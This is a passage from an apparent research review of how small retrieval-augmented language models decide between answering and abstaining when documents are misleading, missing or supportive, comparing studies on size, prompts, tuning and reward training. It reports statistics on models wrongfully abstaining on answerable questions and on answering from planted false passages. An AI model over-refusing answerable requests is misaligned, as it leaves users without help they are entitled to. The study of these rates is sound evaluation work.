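Reasoning about whether the context is sufficient hardly helps. The small average gain comes from Phi, while Qwen's results barely change and Llama answers slightly more of the misleading HotpotQA questions. We would expect this if the models were already checking sufficiency, because more careful reasoning would still find that the false passage answers the question.

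Comparing the model's answer with the one it gives from memory cuts the misleading rate to 13.3%, but it also rejects half of the answers that the model would have got right. Memory is an unreliable check because these models reported an average confidence of 91.4 out of 100 when they answered without documents. The cutoff of 50 therefore filtered out almost nothing, so a wrong answer from memory could override a correct passage. On HotpotQA, the policy had almost no effect on Phi, which declined 95% of questions without documents and so usually had no answer to compare.

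The contradiction check keeps more good answers while giving nearly the same protection. It fails when the model's memory and the false passage contain the same wrong answer. To test how much of the check's loss of good answers came from bad memory, Setiawan gave the checker the reference answer in place of the remembered one, for Llama on Natural Questions. FAC fell from 30.5% to 1.1% in the supportive condition, but only from 63.9% to 58.3% in the degraded one. The checking model may therefore also mistake on-topic passages for contradictions. No working system has the reference answer, and Setiawan presents both memory-based policies as diagnostic tests, not as methods to deploy.

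### Why Phi looks safer

Phi, the smallest model, answered the fewest misleading questions, but it also attempted far fewer questions when every passage was good. Its low number of answers to misleading questions therefore does not necessarily mean it was best at spotting false evidence. Phi alone accounted for about three quarters of the fall in attempts caused by the abstention rule, and its attempts on supportive Natural Questions dropped from 89.0% to 56.2%.

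We can adjust for this general caution by dividing the answer rate with misleading documents by the answer rate with supportive ones. On Natural Questions under the abstention rule, the ratio is 77% for Phi, 79% for Qwen and 83% for Llama. On HotpotQA it is 22%, 22% and 31%. Setiawan makes the same adjustment across all five policies and both question sets, and gets 48.7% for Phi, 48.0% for Qwen and 51.1% for Llama.

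The adjustment removes Phi's advantage over Qwen and most of its advantage over Llama. It is rough, because the supportive rate includes questions that were too hard to edit. Still, it gives no reason to think Phi detects false passages better than Qwen does.

### Wrong answers when evidence is only missing

GRAB-RAG makes missing evidence look like a solved problem for small models, but other studies report many wrong answers without any deliberately planted error.

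The best-known result comes from experiments by Joren and colleagues, which Rashtchian and Juan (2025) summarize in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. They report that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that any added context makes a model more confident. The model tested was Gemma 2 27B, which is too large to count as small here.

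The two figures also cover different sets of questions. The no-context figure covers a whole question set, while the other covers only the questions whose retrieved documents were insufficient, which may well be harder. The same model did much better on the 52 questions with insufficient context in the separate, human-labelled set of 115. It abstained on 55.8%, answered 34.6% wrongly and got 9.6% right. That subset is small, but the difference shows how much the rate depends on the test.

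Joren and colleagues also tested a small model, Mistral 7B, with a prompt that told it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. On MuSiQue, a multi-hop question set, it abstained on only 11.8% of questions and answered 59.4% incorrectly. On HotpotQA, the figures were 9.2% and 44.2%. These results mix sufficient and insufficient contexts, but a little over half of the contexts in each set were insufficient. Even if Mistral had abstained only when the context was insufficient, it would have done so in only about 21% of those cases in MuSiQue and 16% in HotpotQA.

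Other small models also abstain unreliably. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) report that four models of 2 to 7 billion parameters abstained in only 52% to 75% of such cases on average, although the prompt told them to.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on 300 unanswerable questions about features of the video game Minecraft. The game's wiki documented these features only after March 2025, and the searchable documents stop at that date. With five retrieved passages, the models correctly abstained on an average of 56.4% of the questions, and the small Qwen2.5-3B abstained on 35.7%.

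In *DeclineCraft*, however, models abstained more often with retrieval. Without documents, the average abstention rate was only 17.1%. Context therefore doesn't always make models overconfident. One plausible reason is that related documents can show that the needed information is missing. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Llama 3.3 70B answered eight without documents (the correct answer is four). It abstained when given retrieved pages that listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

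Given retrieved pages, Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as an abstention, since the model had no grounds for ruling out a later addition to the game. Counting such replies as abstentions would raise the reported rate.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

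| Study and model | Context | Instruction and format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setiawan, three models of 3.8–8B | On-topic search results without the answer | Abstention rule; field for "answer" or "abstain" | Abstained on at least 99% |
| Rajapakse and de Rijke, four models of 2–7B | Keyword search results, gold documents removed | Told to abstain; reply inside set tags | Scored 52–75% |
| Thakur and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Wiki pages from before the feature existed | May use documents or memory | Abstained on 35.7% |
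| Joren and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | Insufficient by human label | No mention of abstaining; must end with "The answer is:" | Abstained on 55.8% |
| Joren and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Search results, a little over half of contexts insufficient | May reply "I don't know" | Abstained on 9–12% of all questions |

The wording of the instruction explains only part of the difference. In GRAB-RAG, adding the abstention rule cut the share of Natural Questions items with missing evidence that Phi answered from 26.7% to 1.0%. Gemma's prompt didn't offer the option to abstain and required it to finish a sentence that called for an answer. But Llama and Qwen answered at most 3.6% of GRAB-RAG's missing-evidence questions even without the rule, and Mistral rarely abstained although it had explicit permission.

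The output format may matter more. GRAB-RAG makes the model choose between "answer" and "abstain" before it writes any answer, and the software prevents malformed replies. Rajapakse and de Rijke require the reply to sit inside particular tags, so a model that abstains in the wrong format fails the test. Formatting errors could therefore account for some of the apparent gap. None of these studies ran the same contexts with and without a separate field for the decision to answer or abstain, which would be a simple way to find out.

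The choice of noise documents probably also matters. Setiawan removed any search result that contained the correct answer, and no gold passage remained. An insufficient context in MuSiQue may still supply several steps of the reasoning, which could lead a model to guess the last one. Joren and colleagues also count contradictory documents as insufficient, so their category can include misleading evidence.

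In Magic Mushroom's "only noise" test, the rejection rate was 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 45.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, while both models reached 99% or more in GRAB-RAG's missing condition. But much of the noise in Magic Mushroom supports false answers, so its test largely measures how models respond to misleading evidence.

Distracting documents, which contain false information, also cause most of the loss in correctness there. When Zhang and colleagues added one kind of noise at a time, correctness began to decline severely only at about 90% noise for the other three kinds, compared with 50% for the usual mixture.

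But distracting documents also increased abstentions more than the other kinds of noise did, possibly because they contradict the gold documents and sometimes each other. No other passage contradicts the false one in GRAB-RAG, so a model may be more likely to answer from it than from several false passages that disagree.

### Mistaking a related passage for an answer

One proposed explanation is that models treat a passage on the right topic as enough to answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory.

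*DeclineCraft* includes an apparent example of this mistake. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube after one round of retrieval, but after further retrieval it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The reply "1961" in the ferry example is the same error.

When models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, average correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Each question begins with a short scene from the game, which causes retrieval to return related but unhelpful passages. Removing the scene raised correct abstention in all ten models tested. However, the extra rounds changed the prompt as well as the amount of text, so Thakur and colleagues can't attribute the fall in correct abstention to the related passages alone.

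The GRAB-RAG results limit how far this explanation applies to small models. The passages in its missing condition were also on topic, chosen because the search step ranked them highly, yet the models still abstained. The planted passage differed because it stated an answer. Accepting that answer is a different mistake from confusing Sulfur Cubes with Magma Cubes, and making models better at judging whether a passage is sufficient would prevent only the confusion between cubes.

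In GRAB-RAG, under the abstention rule, about a third of the answers to misleading contexts were neither correct nor the planted error. The models gave such answers to roughly 12% of all questions with misleading contexts, but answered 1% or less of the questions when evidence was missing. The edited passage may have made the models more likely to answer in general, even when they didn't copy its claim.

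The grading could also explain some of them. One edited passage replaces "Don Shula" with "Linda Warren" as the football coach with the most wins, but still mentions "Shula" later. A reply of "Shula" would not exactly match the reference answer or copy the planted name. Reading a sample of these answers would show whether they are guesses or partly correct replies.

The mere presence of text may also have an effect. Pandey found that adding context overturned 42–64% of the answers that models had got right without it, largely regardless of the context's quality. But some of those answers became abstentions, so the figure doesn't measure overconfidence.

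### Attention to distracting documents

Another proposed mechanism involves attention, the process by which a language model weights earlier parts of its input as it computes each new piece of text. The model repeats this in each of its layers. If a false document receives a growing share of the weight from layer to layer, it could leave little for the gold document.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with one question they asked Llama 3.1 8B, about the goddess of spring growth in Greek mythology. Once the distracting document had attracted some attention, its share of attention grew through the later layers, and the model answered wrongly. Accurate but unhelpful text competed with the gold document for attention throughout. Low-quality text received some attention early on but almost none after the middle layers, and irrelevant text received very little at any stage.

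An appendix covers two more questions. The model's attention again shifted to false documents when it gave a confused answer about the number of *Beverly Hills Cop* films. Its attention stayed on the gold document for a question about when the *Power Rangers* television series came out, which it answered correctly.

Three selected examples from one model are very weak evidence. They don't show how often attention shifts in this way, or how often a shift leads to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues take the first example as confirmation that irrelevant documents can't influence the output, but a single question can't establish that. It is also unclear whether the shift in attention causes the wrong answer or results from it, since a model already heading towards a false answer might attend more to the document that states it.

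The examples provide even less evidence about abstention. In each, the context included a gold document and the model gave an answer, so the examples concern choosing between documents and don't explain why a model answers when every document is noise. Testing that would require hundreds of such contexts and a way to reduce the model's attention to the false document, to see whether it then abstains or gives a different answer.

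## Whether size, model family or prompt explains the difference

Llama 3.2 1B declined about a third of Magic Mushroom's questions even when all ten documents contained the answer, and Phi-4-mini, the smallest model in GRAB-RAG, was also the most reluctant to answer. It is tempting to conclude that small models abstain more because they are small. Itai and colleagues explain Llama 3.1 8B's over-abstention this way, and the argument has three steps:

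1. A smaller model is less able to work out the answer.
2. A less able model is less certain.
3. A less certain model abstains more often.

Larger models tend to be more accurate. Across 20 open-weight models in DeclineCraft, Thakur and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between parameter count and accuracy, where 1 would mean accuracy always rose with size. But the advantage shrinks when the documents supply the answer. With ten gold documents, Qwen2.5-1.5B was less than five points behind the far larger DeepSeek-V3 on the questions it attempted.

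A model with low ability isn't necessarily uncertain. For example, when the three small models in GRAB-RAG answered without documents, they reported high confidence but got few questions right.

Whether low certainty leads to abstention depends on the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave models a confidence threshold for answering. With the prompt they had used for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time on average above that. With 13 of the 20 prompts they tried next, it abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

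### Questions without documents

The best evidence for the claim comes from Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, who asked 13 models 5,000 short factual questions without documents. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, half of them from the less prominent half of the range. The prompt was just the question, and a judging model decided whether each reply was an abstention. These are the results for the ten open-weight models, in percent:

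| Model | Abstained | Wrong, share of attempts | Correct, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.1 | 75.5 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9 | 76.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2 | 68.3 | 25.6 |
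| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 85.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.9 | 78.1 | 18.4 |

Bang and colleagues conclude that larger models generally refuse less than smaller ones in the same family. This is true of the Mistral and Gemma pairs and of Llama 3.1 from 8B to 70B, but not of Llama 3.1 from 70B to 405B or of the Qwen pair, though the Qwen models differ by only two points.

Llama 3.3 70B abstained 32 percentage points less often than Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release with the same number of parameters. This difference is as large as the one between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Abstention rates among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters ranged from 7.8% to 83.1%, so size alone is a poor predictor of abstention.

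The effect of difficulty gives some support to the argument from size. Llama and Claude models abstained more on questions from obscure pages, about which they presumably had less information. Qwen2.5-7B is a counterexample because it rarely abstained, even though 85.2% of its attempts were wrong.

HalluLens calls all these abstentions "false refusals" on the assumption that the models saw the answers in training. But a small model retains less of what it saw, so some of its abstentions are probably appropriate. Retaining less does not justify abstaining when the answer is in the context.

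### Questions with documents

Magic Mushroom makes it possible to compare the two situations with the same questions. The table regroups the single-hop rejection rates of Zhang and colleagues by size, with the smaller model's rate first:

| Models | No documents | Ten gold documents | Only noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 14.8 → 7.2 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 5.9 → 16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B and 70B | 15.2 → 10.0 | 5.6 → 7.5 | 13.0 → 30.8 |
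| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 65.6 → 34.7 | 13.8 → 9.3 | 45.2 → 45.3 |

Without documents, the larger model abstained less in all three pairs, as the argument predicts. With ten gold documents, it did so only in the Qwen pair. Adding the smallest models doesn't produce a steady trend either. With gold documents, Llama 3.2 1B abstained far more than both larger Llama models, while Qwen2.5-1.5B abstained far less than both larger Qwen models. Pandey's abstention shares for Qwen2.5 were similarly uneven.

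Larger models seem better at abstaining when the documents lack the answer, which isn't the same as abstaining less. The difference in rejection rate between noise-only and gold-only contexts grew with size, from 3.5 to 10.0 points for Llama, from 7.4 to 23.3 for the distilled models and from 31.4 to 36.0 for Qwen. The multi-hop results are less clear. Llama's rejection rate with gold documents fell steadily with size, but the difference between noise and gold documents was smaller for the 70B model than for the 8B one.

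### Newer models

DeclineCraft comes closer to isolating size because it tests several models from the same family with one prompt and one set of questions. The table shows the models' abstention rates, in percent, when given five retrieved passages. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, a setting Gemma 3 lacks.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Answerable, thinking | Unanswerable, thinking |
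|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.9 | 56.7 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 71.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | 50.7 | 1.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.9 | 35.0 | 1.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.1 | 52.0 | 2.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0 | 52.3 | 1.7 | 52.0 |

When the models answered without thinking, the smallest in each family abstained most on answerable questions, but only Gemma 3 4B did so by more than two percentage points. Some of the abstentions in its 7.9% rate may have been justified, because the search missed the intended passage for 9% of the answerable questions.

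On unanswerable questions, Gemma improved with size, but Qwen showed no trend. Thakur and colleagues found no significant association between size and correct abstention across the 20 open-weight models, though a modest effect could easily go undetected with so few models. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3 8B's correct abstention by 28 points, more than any difference between Qwen3 sizes in the table.

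Model family made a large difference too. With thinking turned off, Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3.5 27B on 36.0%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Qwen3.5 models often denied that the item in the question existed, which doesn't count as abstaining.

Other recent results show wide differences between families. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested small models on medical questions. In one setting without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-0.6B abstained on 36.0% of the questions and Qwen3-14B on 31.4%, which fits the claim about size. But Gemma 3 4B abstained on only 1.4% and Phi-4-mini on 0.4%. Adding examples roughly halved Qwen3-14B's abstention rate, to 15.1%, and raised Gemma's to 4.4%.

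Small models can also abstain too little. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters almost never abstained on solvable maths problems but answered more than half of the unsolvable ones.

Very capable models can over-abstain as well. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight commercial models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, from the same company, never did. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Astra is a strong model, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain its high abstention rate.

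### When two families swap places

If caution were a fixed trait of a model family, the ranking of families should stay the same from one test to another. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B instead swap places:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B abstained (%) | Qwen2.5-7B abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluLens, no documents | 83.1 | 13.9 |
| Magic Mushroom, no documents | 14.8 | 65.6 |
| Magic Mushroom, ten gold documents | 2.4 | 13.8 |

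The presence of documents can't explain the reversal, because it also appears when neither test provides any.

Question difficulty could explain why Llama abstained more in HalluLens than on Natural Questions, but not why Qwen abstained far less. HalluLens includes obscure questions, such as how a survey of critics ranked the film *Honeyland*, while Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google. Harder questions should have made Qwen abstain more too.

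How abstentions are counted might also contribute. A judging model can recognise an abstention in any wording, whereas Magic Mushroom prescribes one sentence and may have missed abstentions worded differently. But even if missed abstentions accounted for all 48.4 points of credit that Llama lost on its attempts without documents, its rejection rate would be only 63.2%, well below 83.1%. Missed abstentions also can't explain Qwen's high rate in Magic Mushroom, since correcting for them would raise it further.

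That leaves the prompt as the most likely main cause. The HalluLens prompt contains only the question, while the Magic Mushroom prompt also tells the model to answer directly and to decline unless it is certain. Qwen may rarely abstain unless the prompt tells it to, but then follow that instruction readily. Llama may tend to abstain without being told to, and do so less when told to answer directly. Nobody seems to have tested this, but running both prompts on both sets of questions would be an easy way to do it.

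### Tuning at a fixed size

Comparing versions of the same model rules out size as an explanation. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. They prompted the models to extract the answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages and to reply "NO-RES" if no passage contained it.

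The untuned "base" models were about 20% more accurate on average, but they seldom abstained when the answer was missing and often answered from memory instead. The tuned versions generally abstained more. Llama 2 7B's tuned version did so on 30.23% of the trivia questions whose answer was missing from the single passage provided. (Falcon 7B was an exception and hardly ever abstained after tuning.)

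The tuned models' extra caution sometimes led them to abstain when the passages contained the answer. For one question about a Microsoft file-transfer tool, the base version of Mistral 7B found the answer in the passages, but the tuned version replied "NO-RES". When the researchers removed the instruction to abstain, tuned Llama 2's accuracy on trivia questions with one passage rose from 32.59% to 47.29%, while the base model gained only about two points. Some of the base models' apparent advantage therefore came from answering more often.

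These models are old, but newer experiments also show that tuning matters, even when the number of parameters stays the same. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Phi-3.5-mini chose "Cannot be determined" on 12.0% of common-sense questions before further training and 42.2% after, although that option was never correct. In *AbstentionOPSD*, ten training updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem nearly tripled Qwen3-4B's abstention on graduate-level science questions, to 72.5%.

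### Prompts and the number of documents

Changing the prompt can have an equally large effect without any training. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* tested GPT-4o-mini on RGB using GraphRAG, a method that first turns the documents into a network of entities and their relationships. As given earlier, the model's rejection rate was 12.66% with GraphRAG's default prompt and 42.66% with one that told it to rely on the documents and supplied a sentence for declining. Both runs used the same model, so neither size nor family can explain the 30-point difference.

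When the documents were false, GPT-4o-mini answered none of the questions correctly with the documents-only prompt, compared with 35.35% with a GraphRAG prompt that also let it use its own knowledge.

A prompt can also create or remove an apparent effect of size. Zhang and colleagues tested Chain-of-Note, which asks the model to write notes on the documents and discuss their relevance before answering. These are the rejection rates and correctness with ten gold documents:

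| Model | Plain prompt: rejection / correctness | Chain-of-Note: rejection / correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.1 / 41.7 | 6.4 / 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 / 84.1 | 3.5 / 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 / 88.0 | 3.7 / 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 / 72.7 | 9.3 / 76.7 |

The two Llama models' rejection rates differ by 31.7 points with the plain prompt but by only 2.9 with Chain-of-Note. Llama 3.2 1B could evidently use most of these documents, so its size alone doesn't explain its high rejection rate with the plain prompt. Switching to Chain-of-Note made Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly more cautious. GRAB-RAG's abstention rule also affected Phi much more than the other two models, so a comparison of sizes under one prompt may not hold under another.

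The number of passages also affects the rejection rate. Cuconasu and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 45.16% to 13.46% when they increased the passages from five to eight. The rate covers only Natural Questions items whose answer was missing from the passages. The added passages contained some of those answers, which reduced the set from about 1,406 questions to about 1,218, based on the published search results. Even if the model had abstained with five passages on every question that later dropped out, the rate would have fallen only to about 37%, so most of the change must reflect different behaviour on the remaining questions.

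However, the researchers ran this version in an unusual way, without its chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply during tuning. Without them, the model produced random text when given fewer than four passages. With the template, its rejection rate averaged 34%, and the study describes no similar fall. The template also made Mistral 7B abstain much more often, but made Llama 2 7B abstain only rarely.

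In more ordinary conditions, extra passages have a smaller effect. When Thakur and colleagues increased the number of passages from five to ten, the average correct abstention rate across 11 models fell from 56.8% to 51.7%. In a separate run, going from one passage to ten lowered Llama 3.3 70B's rate from 81.7% to 69.0% but left Qwen3 32B's almost unchanged.

### What a test of size would need

None of these studies varies size alone. DeclineCraft's Qwen3 comparison comes closest, but models released under one name may have been tuned differently, and the researchers could not control that.

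A better test would take base models of several sizes from one family, all trained on the same text, and give them the same instruction tuning. A research group could afford this if the largest model had about 8 billion parameters. Every model would then answer the same questions with the same documents, once with verified gold passages and once with passages that don't contain the answer. A further run with a prompt that forbids abstention would measure the models' ability to answer separately from their tendency to abstain.

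All the models should receive the same prompt, but the researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several prompts, including a bare question, an explicit abstention rule and a note-taking instruction. If larger models abstained less with gold passages under every prompt, that would be good evidence that size itself matters. If they abstained less under some prompts and more under others, a rejection rate would describe a combination of model and prompt, and developers would have to measure it again whenever they changed either.

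## Training and system changes that shift the balance

A developer can retrain the model, change the prompt or the retrieval method, or let a separate program decide whether the model should answer. Many of these changes make the model abstain more often, which reduces wrong answers almost automatically. Their value depends on whether the extra abstentions fall on questions the model would otherwise have answered wrongly.

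Two rates help to check this. The *correct abstention rate* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and the *wrongful abstention rate* is the share of answerable ones. (If "answerable" depends only on the context, wrongful abstention is the same as over-abstention.)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 answerable questions and 40 of 100 unanswerable ones. Discarding half of its answers at random would raise the correct abstention rate from 60% to 80%, but it would also raise the wrongful abstention rate from 20% to 60%. The model would be no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Abstention becomes more accurate only if a method removes a larger share of answers to unanswerable questions than of answers to answerable ones.

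### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Rajapakse and de Rijke used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. They first tested four untrained small models in three settings: gold documents alone, gold documents mixed with other search results (distractors), and distractors alone. In the last setting the right reply was the code "NO-RES". These are averages over four question sets, in percent:

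| Model | Correct, gold only | Correct, gold and distractors | Abstained, distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 48.4 | 41.9 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 37.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.3 | 40.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 33.6 | 74.9 |

The largest model gave the most correct answers but abstained least when the evidence was missing. Qwen did the reverse when distractors were present.

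Rajapakse and de Rijke then trained Llama 3.2 3B on BeerQA, a set of multi-hop questions, including versions with distractors and versions without gold documents. The reward for each reply was:

reward = relevance + 0.8 × quality + correctness + format

- **Relevance:** A ranking model scores how relevant the written reasoning is to the question, then subtracts the score of the most relevant single document. The result is positive only if the reasoning beats every document, which should encourage the model to combine evidence.
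- **Quality:** Another model scores fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- **Correctness:** The reply gains points if it matches the target, which is "NO-RES" when the gold documents are missing, and loses the same number if it doesn't. The number rises from 3 to 7 during training.
- **Format:** The reply gains or loses one point depending on whether it uses the required tags.

A further penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

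The correctness term penalizes abstaining on an answerable question as much as answering wrongly. An unsure model therefore scores best by abstaining whenever the evidence is more likely to be missing than its best answer is to be right. Training on many unanswerable questions could easily make abstention the better choice.

To isolate the relevance term, the researchers also trained a version without it, called "plain" below:

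| Llama 3.2 3B | Correct abstention | Wrongful, gold only | Wrongful, gold and distractors | Correct answers, gold and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 9.94 | 16.98 | 40.0 |
| Plain training | 94.6 | 35.88 | 46.93 | 44.1 |
| Full reward | 90.3 | 28.22 | 36.27 | 53.5 |

Plain training looks best if we read only the first column. But it added 32 points of correct abstention and 26 points of wrongful abstention, even with nothing but gold documents in the context. The full reward gave up some correct abstention for fewer wrongful ones and more correct answers. (The abstract's gains of 43.3% for abstention and 39.8% with distractors are relative. The averages in the table give 44% and 34%.)

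StrategyQA distorts these averages. It has only 229 test questions, all yes-or-no, and their reasoning steps are often unstated. With distractors present, the fully trained model had a wrongful abstention rate of 85.58% and an accuracy of 34.5%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same replies.

Without StrategyQA, the full reward looks much better. It raises correct abstention from 63.0% to 87.3%, while wrongful abstention with distractors rises only from 16.9% to 19.8%. Plain training raises correct abstention to 93.0% and wrongful abstention to 31.9%. If 80 of every 100 questions were answerable, plain training would add about 6 correct abstentions and 12 wrongful ones, while the full reward would add about 5 correct and 2 wrongful. With only gold documents, though, the full reward nearly doubles wrongful abstention on these three sets, from 10.2%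 to 19.4%.

Some of the gain in correct abstention may also come from better formatting. Before training, Llama got only about 35% of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions right with gold documents, worse than guessing, even though it seldom abstained. Many replies probably failed because they lacked the required tags.

### Training abstention only where documents and memory both fail

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) took models that other researchers had trained to answer despite noise and trained them further for the combined standard, which Thakur and colleagues also apply in DeclineCraft. One of the starting models, a version of Llama 2 7B by Fang and colleagues, never abstained in the tests.

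The method first sorts the training questions into four groups. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly often enough without documents. GPT-4o then judges whether the three retrieved passages contain or directly imply the answer. Its judgements matched the human majority on 93 of 100 examples.

Next, the researchers build pairs of preferred and rejected replies. If the documents or the model's memory can supply the answer, the correct answer is preferred and "I don't know" is rejected. If neither can, "I don't know" is preferred, and the rejected replies include even the correct answer, because the model could only have guessed it.

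Training on a pair minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(τ × [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)])

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a reply, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Two smaller terms train the model to reproduce the preferred reply and predict which of the four groups a question belongs to.

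The researchers varied the share of training examples whose preferred reply was "I don't know". The table shows the effect on Llama 2 7B, in percent, with the wrongful rates calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Training examples preferring "I don't know" | Correct abstention | Wrongful abstention | Correct answers, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| 30 | 32 | 4 | 71 |
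| 50 | 43 | 6 | 71 |
| 70 | 65 | 21 | 64 |
| 90 | 66 | 37 | 43 |

Increases up to 50% make abstention much more accurate, with almost no loss of correct answers. Going from 70% to 90% makes abstention more frequent but not more accurate, because nearly all the extra abstentions are on answerable questions. The main results use 70%, which gives the highest overall score when a correct abstention counts as much as a correct answer. A developer who is more concerned about losing correct answers might prefer 50%.

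At the 70% setting, Llama 2 7B's correct answers fell from about 46% to 42% of all questions, but its wrong answers fell from 54% to 22%. Llama 3 8B started from a different noise-trained version. Its correct answers rose from about 43% to 46%, and its wrong answers fell from 53% to 22%.

When the researchers removed the preference loss and trained Llama 2 7B only to reproduce good replies, correct abstention rose to 79%, but wrongful abstention reached about 54%. Training with "I don't know" as the rejected reply to answerable questions apparently teaches the model when not to abstain.

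Sorting the questions by their documents alone gave 77% and about 33%. Part of that 33% would be correct under the context-only standard. But questions that only the model's memory could answer made up about 7% of the test pool, so they account for at most a third of the wrongful abstentions.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to abstain when the context had been deliberately falsified. The harmonic mean of its abstention precision and recall was 81.1%, which is encouraging because instructions work poorly against false documents. But the training and test contexts came from the same collection, so the model may have learned how that collection's false passages are written.

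### Training very small models to rely on the context

Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026), in *OCC-RAG*, instead trained models to disregard their own knowledge. They continued training two Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on about 3.25 million questions written by a larger model. Only 43,000, or 1.3%, were unanswerable. To make these difficult, the researchers removed parts of the evidence until a separate reading model no longer found the answer, but kept related material in the context.

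The trained models write a fixed sequence of sections. They analyse the question, quote the relevant sources, reason from the quotations, label the question answerable or unanswerable, and then answer. The label makes the decision to abstain an explicit training target.

The table compares them with ordinary Qwen3 models in thinking mode, on MuSiQue and its unanswerable counterpart, in percent:

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Correct, answerable |
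|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.0 | 17.2 |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 86.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8 | 30.7 |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 87.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 | 43.9 |

The gains are impressive for models this small, especially at 0.6 billion parameters, but Savkin and colleagues don't report wrongful abstention. OCC-RAG-1.7B failed to correctly answer 61.8% of the answerable questions, and any number of those failures could be abstentions. Correct answers rose along with abstentions, so the training did more than make the models decline. Wrongful abstention could still have increased, though, while better reasoning produced the extra correct answers.

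Relying on the context also leads to errors when the context is false. In one example, OCC-RAG-1.7B is given a passage stating that Charles de Gaulle became the first US president in 2022. It names de Gaulle as the first president, and the researchers count this as the desired, faithful answer. A developer who can't be sure the documents are accurate should expect this training to make the model more likely to copy their errors.

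### Methods that change how the model uses search results

Zhang and colleagues tested four methods in Magic Mushroom that need no retraining of the answering model:

- **Chain-of-Note** has the model take notes on the documents before it answers.
- **SKR** first asks the model whether it needs more information, and supplies documents only if it does.
- **DRAGIN** triggers retrieval during writing, when the model's confidence is low.
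- **CRAG** scores the documents before the model answers and filters or refines them, with an optional web search.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B on single-hop questions show correctness first and the rejection rate second:

| Method | No noise | 50% noise | 90% noise | Only noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 72.7 / 13.8 | 62.9 / 18.3 | 27.5 / 37.9 | 7.4 / 45.2 |
| Chain-of-Note | 76.7 / 9.3 | 64.6 / 9.1 | 31.2 / 15.2 | 10.4 / 17.9 |
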